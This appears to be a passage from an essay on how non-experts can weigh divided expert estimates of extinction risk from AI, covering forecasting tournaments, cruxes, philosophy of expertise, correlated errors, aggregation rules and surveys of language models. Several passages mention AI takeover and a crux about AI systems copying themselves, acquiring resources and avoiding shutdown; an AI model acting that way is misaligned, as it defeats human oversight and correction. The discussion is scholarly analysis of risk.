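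The superforecasters' answers show that people can study the question and conclude that extinction from AI is unlikely without being paid to think so. The answers do not rule out that money influences Nvidia's executives, who may have reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Superforecasters could also have a self-interested reason to give low estimates, because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts this explanation in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), because most of the rewards were for other things and a forecaster would gain almost nothing by misreporting such a low probability.

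### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment would produce a shared estimate.

Their explanation resembles motivated reasoning, but without a financial motive. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because they faced no risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

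The second finding is stronger evidence of bias, because overestimating how many people share one's fears is a mistake whatever AI turns out to do. The first could arise without bias, since someone who thinks that only far more capable systems could kill everyone should make alarming forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

The format may also have been at fault. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and that the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over the 59 questions. McCluskey added that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recall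 anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. One commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues gave a much smaller group more time and help. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them.

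The two groups debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's beliefs. The sceptics read essays that made the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The organisers paid everyone by the hour. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

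The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
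| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end of the study, the least worried of the concerned participants still gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had responded to the risk since the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the definition of catastrophe did not include.

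Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's list of the other's arguments largely matched what the other group wrote for itself. Nor can unfamiliarity, which Field suggested as a reason why AI researchers dismiss the risk, explain the views of these 11 sceptics, who studied the arguments for weeks and whose median forecast rose by 0.02 of a percentage point. Some participants did complain that the other side had misunderstood them, however, and summarising an argument is a modest test of understanding it.

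### Questions that could change their minds

The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would, on average, change their estimates the most. They and the organisers thought of about 250 and made quick forecasts on 33. For each one, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the p(doom) they would then have. Their p(doom) after a no follows from a rule of probability:

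p(doom) now = P(yes) × p(doom after yes) + P(no) × p(doom after no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a yes answer, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. A no answer must then raise her estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would worry them more. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

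The reason is partly arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already averages out to 0.1%. Even an open-minded sceptic who starts that low must therefore expect to stay low.

The concerned participants would learn most about AI risk from progress in AI alignment, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking by AI systems. Neither group would learn much from commonly discussed subjects, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years.

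Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal new evidence, though they allow that people may just follow their peers. If some do, AI safety researchers and superforecasters could both be under social pressure that declarations of financial interests would not reveal.

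A demonstration might also settle less than the participants expected. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people's existing opinions could affect how they interpret an event such as an AI system resisting shutdown. Hinton and LeCun later interpreted the Hugging Face attack in opposite ways.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. Participants estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the human population or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned participants' median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

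The two groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

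A sceptic could, without contradiction, estimate the risk at 30% over a thousand years and very low for this century. If the yearly risk stayed constant, that 30% would imply only about a 2.7% chance by 2100, and that would cover all the harms on the list, including those far milder than extinction. The similar estimates of 30% and 40% therefore do not show agreement about whether AI will kill everyone.

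Unlike Ng and Huang, these sceptics had no company's product to defend, and they combined a low p(doom) with a willingness to take precautions. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". An expert who cites such low estimates as a reason to do nothing is adding a policy judgment that many of these sceptics did not share.

The two sides still disagreed widely about this century when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Their disagreement was therefore about more than whether a catastrophe would leave a few survivors.

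### General outlook and the burden of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they placed the burden of proof on anyone predicting extinction within decades. The concerned participants reasoned that other species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents when humans spread across the world. They therefore thought that anyone who expects humanity to be safe needs to make a strong case.

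Whether a forecaster counts the steps to extinction or the steps to survival can matter more than any particular fact about AI. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50% once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 80% once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. None of these step probabilities sounds extreme, but they lead one person to think disaster unlikely and another to expect it. The sceptical participants stressed how many steps lead to extinction, while some of the concerned participants stressed how many problems people would have to solve to avoid it.

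The groups also differed over what counts as evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on an argument with several logical steps, such as Russell's, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes a similar divide among machine-learning researchers. In the commenter's view, those who dismiss the risk doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without relevant data, more than they fear making extreme predictions.

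One result from the 2022 tournament supports an explanation of this kind. Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. A general expectation that the world will stay much as it is would lower all three estimates, whereas a financial interest in AI would not lower estimates for nuclear war. But this expectation cannot fully explain the disagreement, because experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

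Outlook could also explain why people's jobs and opinions are correlated, through a selection effect. Someone who trusts long chains of reasoning is more likely to be moved by Russell's argument and take a job in AI safety, and someone who trusts past frequencies is more likely to enjoy forecasting tournaments and do well in them.

The account partly restates what it is meant to explain, because saying that sceptics distrust theoretical arguments for AI risk is close to saying that they are sceptics. The evidence comes mostly from what 22 people wrote about their reasoning, and people are poor judges of their own biases. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves leave open whether motivated reasoning played a part.

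### Who underestimated AI progress

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

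| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters expected an Olympiad gold in 2035, which was ten years too late, and the experts expected it in 2030, which was five years too late. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but Alexander mentions a 2023 leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

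Each row of the table favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between about 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the results were independent. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving in general, so their combined weight is closer to that of one result than of four.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts about AI but more accurate about climate technology, because they believed that the world changes slowly and expected less change in both fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million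 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

Both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public. But on average, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which are easy to predict with such rules.

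### Accuracy on benchmarks and accuracy on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gives outsiders little help in choosing between high and low estimates of extinction risk.

The superforecasters' errors about AI do not discredit their 0.38% estimate, because the two sides did not mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Both groups in the 2023 study expected very capable AI by 2100. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, compared with the AI experts' 3%. Most of the gap therefore remains even if the experts are right about how fast AI is improving.

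Predicting extinction is also a different task from predicting a benchmark score. A forecaster can get a score roughly right two or three years ahead by extending the trend in earlier scores. There is no such trend for extinction, which depends on what goals AI systems acquire, whether people notice a problem and how they respond. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted in 1920 how fast cars would become would not have known how many people they would kill, because that also depended on roads, laws and drivers.

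The errors matter for anyone whose low estimate depends on AI improving slowly. If AGI comes sooner than they expected, researchers will have had less time to work on alignment. Alexander raises this point but doubts that it would change the minds of people who put the probability of extinction at 0.4%.

More results will arrive in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also set up a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI roughly every month, which should eventually produce a much larger record than four test results. That record still would not show how well skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over to the rest of the century.

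### Who took part

The experts volunteered, and the organisers looked for some of them among people already interested in existential risk. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* was a call for applicants on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and includes many of the people worried about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended one of the movement's meetups. The gap between the groups could partly be a gap between people inside and outside this movement.

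This probably did not inflate the AI experts' 3% by much, because the far larger AI Impacts surveys found medians of 5% or 10%, although for a broader outcome. It matters more for the question of self-interest. The tournament recorded what generalists with no stake in AI thought, but its published medians do not separate company researchers from academics, so we cannot tell from them whether a salary from an AI company lowers anyone's estimate.

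Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for the 2023 study because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not measure how divided experts are in general. The study can show only whether people who start far apart move closer together, and with 11 people on each side, it could not have detected a small effect of argument.

The timing of the 2022 tournament may also have mattered, because it ended before the release of ChatGPT, which changed how many people thought about AI. According to Alexander, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. The 11 sceptics hardly changed their estimates in the spring of 2023, however, so only some forecasters became more worried as AI systems improved.

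The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the effect on the tournament's participants was smaller, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the participants, and very small estimates such as Ng's may be less precise than they look.

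### Rewards for a question nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments work because people who are wrong eventually find out. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the organisers' plan, acknowledged that existential risk would need "a new generation of forecasting tournaments". Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival until 2100 would barely distinguish between the forecasters. Suppose someone thinks the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the true risk. The probability of survival is 97% under the first figure and 99.62% under the second, so survival should lower their confidence in the experts' figure only from 50% to 49.3%. With the 2023 study's figures of 20% and 0.12%, their confidence in the higher figure would still be 44%.

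Reciprocal scoring judges participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts, because the actual outcome is not yet known. Participants gave their own forecasts separately, so the rule did not directly penalize unusual views. But it did not reward correct ones either, so a participant who saw a danger that everyone else had missed would have earned nothing extra for it unless they persuaded the others.

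The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Sceptics could take this as a sign that better judges worry less, and past experiments do link this skill to short-term accuracy. But superforecasters made up more than half of the tournament and know well how one another think, so they may have scored highly because they were predicting people like themselves. On the scored questions, accuracy about real events was not linked to lower estimates of risk, which is some reason to doubt the sceptical reading.

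## How a non-expert can weigh divided experts

Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, a non-expert has to judge the forecasters by other means. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked when a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other. His novice does not trust their own opinions on the subject enough to rely on them in choosing between the experts. The novice can still consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman called his conclusions "decidedly mixed". On existential risk from AI, all five kinds of evidence help less than they usually do.

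### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can check the steps of an argument, or watch the experts argue and infer which of them knows more. In Goldman's example of the second method, one expert rebuts every point the other makes, but the other rebuts none. A novice can notice this without understanding the points. Quick and fluent replies are much weaker evidence, because a practised debater can sound better informed than he is.

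Russell's argument is unusually easy for a non-expert to check directly, because most of its steps involve everyday ideas such as objectives and off switches. But a non-expert can't judge whether systems trained with today's methods would pursue an objective as relentlessly as the argument requires. Only specialists can, and they disagree. Following their debate doesn't settle the question either, because each side still has answers to the other's objections.

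The number of experts on each side is mainly evidence against the extreme views. Most AI researchers give a p(doom) far above Ng's but far below 100%. Goldman thinks a novice can be justified in siding with a near-unanimous field, but often not with a modest majority, because the minority may be more reliable or may have reached its view more independently.

Credentials help even less. Goldman treats a degree or a prize as a form of agreement, since established experts award it to people who have mastered what those experts consider the basics of the field. There is no credential for predicting extinction, and a non-expert cannot use the Turing Award to choose between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, because all three have it.

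Goldman says that if only one of two experts has a reason to lie, the novice should trust the other one more. That rule helps little when both have something to gain. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case. Discounting both sides by a similar amount does little to help the novice choose between them.

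Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. For example, researchers might routinely exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. A novice who asked a second member of the field would then hear the same exaggeration. AI safety researchers could overstate the danger, and researchers who build AI could overstate how well they understand their systems.

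Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that date anyone there can look up and check. A novice who sees astronomers get many such predictions right can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that they have expertise.

No one who needs to know whether a claim about extinction is true can ever check it in this way. AI experts have a better record than superforecasters on AI progress, but that record is little help in judging claims about extinction, because short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk.

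### Which expertise the question needs

Goldman's novice at least knows which field to consult. For existential risk from AI, the right field is unclear, because the risk depends on machines, people and governments, and no profession studies all three.

| Expertise | What it helps to judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI models | What today's methods can do and how fast they are improving | How governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system |
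| Studying how models fail | Whether models deceive, resist control or pursue goals nobody intended | Whether failures in today's models will carry over to far more capable ones |
| Forecasting | How often dramatic predictions come true, and how to avoid overconfidence | Events with no close precedent |
| Studying institutions | Whether companies and states notice dangers and act on them in time | What the technology will be able to do |

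An expert's p(doom) can depend mostly on judgments outside their field. Suppose a woman who builds AI models thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will surpass people this century, and a 30% chance that such a system would then have goals that conflict with theirs. She also has to estimate the chance that people would fail to stop it. If she says 5%, her p(doom) is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05, or about 1.4%. If she says 50%, it is 13.5%. Her skill at building models does little to help her choose between these figures, even though the choice changes her p(doom) tenfold.

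A novice could ask each kind of expert only about their own part of the question and multiply the probabilities they give. This would at least stop people from using their authority on one part to make claims about another. But specialists in the same part disagree, and the result depends on how the novice divides up the question. Participants in the 2023 forecasting study found that it mattered whether they counted steps to extinction or steps to survival.

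Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answers in a field from knowing the state of the debate, meaning what evidence and arguments exist and what leading researchers think of them. AI safety researchers probably know the debate about extinction best, since they read about it for a living. They are therefore good people to learn the arguments from, including the arguments against their own view. But their knowledge of the debate does not show that they are right about the danger, just as theologians' knowledge of the arguments for God's existence does not show that God exists.

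### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Non-experts can judge experts by their track records when the results are visible. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen gives the example of a driver who knows nothing about engines but can see that the mechanic got the car to start again. Some fields have no such test, but outsiders can judge them through another field that does. Most people cannot evaluate particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. Nguyen calls a field with neither a visible test nor such a link a cognitive island. Only people who already have some expertise in such a field can recognise its experts. He thinks the likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics.

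Non-experts can check some of what AI researchers claim to know. Anyone can see that a chatbot answers questions, which is good evidence that its makers know how to make chatbots. But a working chatbot supports its makers' views on extinction much less than a working reactor supports physicists' views on physics. A reactor would not work if the physicists were badly wrong, but a chatbot works equally well whether its makers' p(doom) is too high or too low.

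The question of extinction is perhaps closer to what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, where tests exist but are so obscure that the field can function like an island for a time. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Outsiders can see incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but they need experts to interpret them, and the experts disagree about what they mean.

Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields in which it takes expertise to evaluate experts. People with some judgment of their own can still find better judges in these fields. Nguyen describes an academic adviser whose arguments keep making a student's considered opinions look naive in retrospect. The student can conclude that the adviser knows more, even though they started out disagreeing. Readers of the AI debate could likewise notice whose arguments still seem good to them a month later.

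A reader who starts with poor judgment may use it to choose which experts to trust. Someone who finds Russell more perceptive than LeCun will read more people like Russell and grow more confident. The same will happen to someone who prefers LeCun. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

For the same reason, opponents struggle to agree on a neutral panel. Nguyen observes that libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still trust different economists. A government seeking advice on extinction from AI could appoint superforecasters or AI safety researchers, but each camp would have principled reasons to reject the other's panel.

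*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes a more pessimistic view than Goldman or Nguyen. It argues that when experts conflict, assessing their reliability may not reliably give a novice a better-justified opinion. That is probably true if the novice hopes to identify which expert is right, but a novice can learn that some estimates deserve very little weight without learning which of the others is best.

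### Why a thousand experts can count as three

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by counting the followers. The same is true of someone who copies the guru only some of the time, if that person is as likely to copy the guru's mistakes as his correct beliefs. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong.

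In the earlier worked example, the independent expert's warning raises a listener's probability that the risk is serious from 20% to 47%. A second warning from an equally reliable person who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to 75%. If the second person simply repeats the first, the probability stays at 47%. If he has heard her warning and is inclined to agree, he might repeat it with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not. His warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the listener's probability from 47% to about 57%.

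In *When experts disagree*, Coady says he thinks that Goldman's rule is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the rule is that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. If a careful scientist examines Hinton's reasoning, finds it sound and then defers to him on everything else, her deference is some evidence that he is reliable, and much stronger evidence than the deference of a thousand people who follow him because he is famous.

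Statisticians can put a number on the loss. Suppose that the experts' estimates are all equally prone to error, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the variance of one expert's error is σ², the variance of the error in the average of n experts is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

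effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of experts | Effective number if ρ = 0 | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand experts count as about three independent ones, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/0.3, or 3.33. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that such limits "tend to be remarkably low". The remedies in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) include training experts in ways that make their opinions more independent.

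Nobody knows the correlation for AI experts, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers. But AI researchers learn the same methods, read many of the same papers and hear the same famous p(doom) estimates. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people's predictions become more alike when they can see one another's, and that this can make the crowd less accurate. Surveying 1,580 researchers instead of 100 gives a better estimate of what the field thinks, but hardly reduces an error that the whole field shares.

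The formula is about shared errors, but people can agree without sharing any. Astronomers agree about eclipses because each can work out the right date. A novice can therefore ask how the experts came to agree. Someone who became worried after reading Bostrom and joining an AI safety group adds little evidence beyond that of others who did the same. Hinton and Bengio add more because they had long careers in neural networks before they began to warn about the technology, although they know each other and the same arguments. Likewise, superforecasters with no connection to AI companies add more to the sceptics' case than another Nvidia executive would.

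### Asking 241 language models

A non-expert faced with divided experts might ask a chatbot. In November 2026, Kauk put the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at every available level of reasoning (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. With extra reasoning, they gave wider ranges, but their best estimates barely changed.

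The models' agreement is less impressive because, as Kauk himself says, they are not independent. Their developers trained them on overlapping collections of human writing, which include published p(doom)s, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Few of the models could have learned the 10% median from the 2024 AI Impacts survey, which appeared only two months before Kauk's test. But 10% was already the median for one of the questions in 2023, and it is the low end of both Hinton's range and Amodei's.

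Goldman's test leads to the same conclusion. A language model's answer is evidence about the risk only if it would have been different had the risk been different. If the true risk were 0.1%, but people had published the same articles and surveys, the models' estimates would probably still have been about 10%. Someone who consults the experts and then a chatbot may therefore be getting the same experts' views twice.

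Language models also share errors on questions that have better answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models on whether one statement follows from another, and found that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula above, that result implies a correlation of about 0.44. If the same correlation applied to Kauk's question, which is only a guess, his 241 models would be worth about 2.3 independent ones.

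One of Kauk's results is harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Perhaps the more capable models understand more about what AI can do. They may also have retained more of what people worried about AI have written, or their developers may have trained them differently. Developers influence how their models talk about contested subjects, and the companies that make the most expensive models have an interest in this one. Kauk suggests testing whether models would give similar estimates if developers left published ones out of the training data. Similar estimates from models trained this way would be much better evidence.

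### Three ways to average 1%, 5% and 50%

A novice who has chosen some experts still has to combine their answers. Suppose that three equally trusted experts put the risk at 1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is about 19% and the median is 5%. A less familiar rule converts each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back. The odds here are 1/99, 5/95 and 1, and their geometric mean is about 0.081, which is a probability of about 7.5%. The combined estimate therefore varies almost fourfold depending on the rule.

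The second and third rows of the table show what happens if one expert becomes more extreme. The 0.00001% figure is Ng's one in 10 million.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 50% | 19% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 0.00001%, 5%, 50% | 18% | 5% | 0.17% |
| 1%, 5%, 99% | 35% | 5% | 27% |

The mean is the right rule if the novice thinks exactly one of the experts has understood the situation but has no idea which. There is then a one-in-three chance that the risk is 50%, which alone contributes almost 17 percentage points to the mean. But someone who exaggerates the risk can raise the mean a lot, while someone who understates it can barely lower it. The mean therefore favours the side that warns when both sides may exaggerate their case.

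The median protects against exaggeration in both directions, which is a good reason to quote it when some people answer a survey carelessly or for effect. But it also hides sincere and well-founded alarm. If 49% of a field became certain of catastrophe and everyone else still said 5%, the median would stay at 5%.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether a novice combines the experts' estimates before or after they account for new evidence. Suppose all three experts learn something that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. With the geometric mean of odds, the novice gets about 20% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, he gets 41% if he combines the estimates first and 31% if he combines them afterwards. The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to tiny numbers. A single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate 0%, whatever the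 other experts say. Some AI researchers do answer 0%, so an analyst has to replace their answers with a small number, and the choice of number can decide the result.

All three rules also assume that the experts draw on much the same evidence. If two experts each moved from 20% to 47% on independent evidence, their average would still be 47%, although their combined evidence supports 75%, as in the earlier example. For extinction from AI, where everyone has read similar arguments, averaging is probably closer to the truth than adding up the evidence. A novice who wants one number should choose the rule before seeing which answer it gives. Reporting that sensible rules give anything from 5% to 19% would be more honest.

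### A Harvard audience before and after

People usually hear one expert speak rather than hearing them all and combining their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how this affected an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

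Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between seven broad bands and the median moved up by one band. Fifty-four people chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

The least informed group, 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, changed their estimates the most. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's confidence rose more than anyone else's. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

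Soares gave the talk and co-authored both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. This probably matters little, because the main figures are simple. It matters more that the audience had chosen to attend, that people may have felt they ought to be more worried after such a talk, and that nobody gave an equally long talk on the other side. An able sceptic might have moved the same newcomers in the opposite direction.

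The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the size of the risk, since a persuasive talk would probably have had this effect whether the risk was high or low. It is better evidence that newcomers change their views a lot after hearing one expert. Perhaps they should hear from the other side before becoming more confident. The well-informed sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study hardly changed their views after eight weeks of argument, though this may be because they were too stubborn rather than because they knew more.

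### Deferring and judging for oneself

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between equals. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), and David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), defend versions of the view that people should give the opinion of an equally informed and able person about as much weight as their own. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, one getting $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer. Neither can argue that the other must have made a mistake because the other's answer is wrong, since they disagree about which answer is wrong.

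If Hinton and LeCun are equals in this sense, each should have moved a long way towards the other's view. But Elga sees an exception in complicated disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so neither has to regard the other as an equal on the subject. Hinton and LeCun might make a similar argument, since experts who disagree about extinction also tend to disagree about the prospects of today's methods and how far to trust a theoretical argument.

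Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that what people should believe depends on the evidence. If Hinton has assessed it correctly and LeCun has not, Hinton need not revise his view merely because LeCun disagrees. Kelly later gave other people's opinions more weight, but still counted them alongside the original evidence. The usual objection is that whoever is mistaken feels just as sure as whoever is right. Kelly's view is attractive for experts who can keep checking the evidence. It offers little to a novice who cannot check it at all, though most novices can assess parts of Russell's argument.

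Gregory Lewis took the case for deference further in his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He recommends keeping two estimates, one based on a person's own assessment of the arguments and one that also takes into account what everyone else thinks. A reader who finds Russell's argument overwhelming might have a p(doom) of 60% on the first estimate and 8% on the second. She can still discuss the argument on its merits, but should base her decisions on the second estimate, because many people as clever as she is have read the same argument without finding it overwhelming.

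Yudkowsky attacked this attitude in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in the same year. He argued that whether to trust a consensus depends on the incentives of the people who form it. If people can make money by correcting errors in a large company's share price, outsiders should assume that they can't beat the market. But where nobody gains by correcting an error, experts can stay wrong for a long time. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He thought its monetary policy was plainly too tight, and he considered himself vindicated when the bank loosened it and the economy improved. He also complained that modesty makes careful people too timid but has no effect on cranks, who do not practise it.

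Yudkowsky has a stake in this argument, since he had spent years warning of a danger that most AI researchers did not take seriously. One successful example is also weak evidence of how often people who overrule experts are right. But his test is useful. Researchers have little to gain or lose from the accuracy of their p(doom), so their consensus deserves less trust than a market price. The same incentives apply to AI safety researchers, including Yudkowsky.

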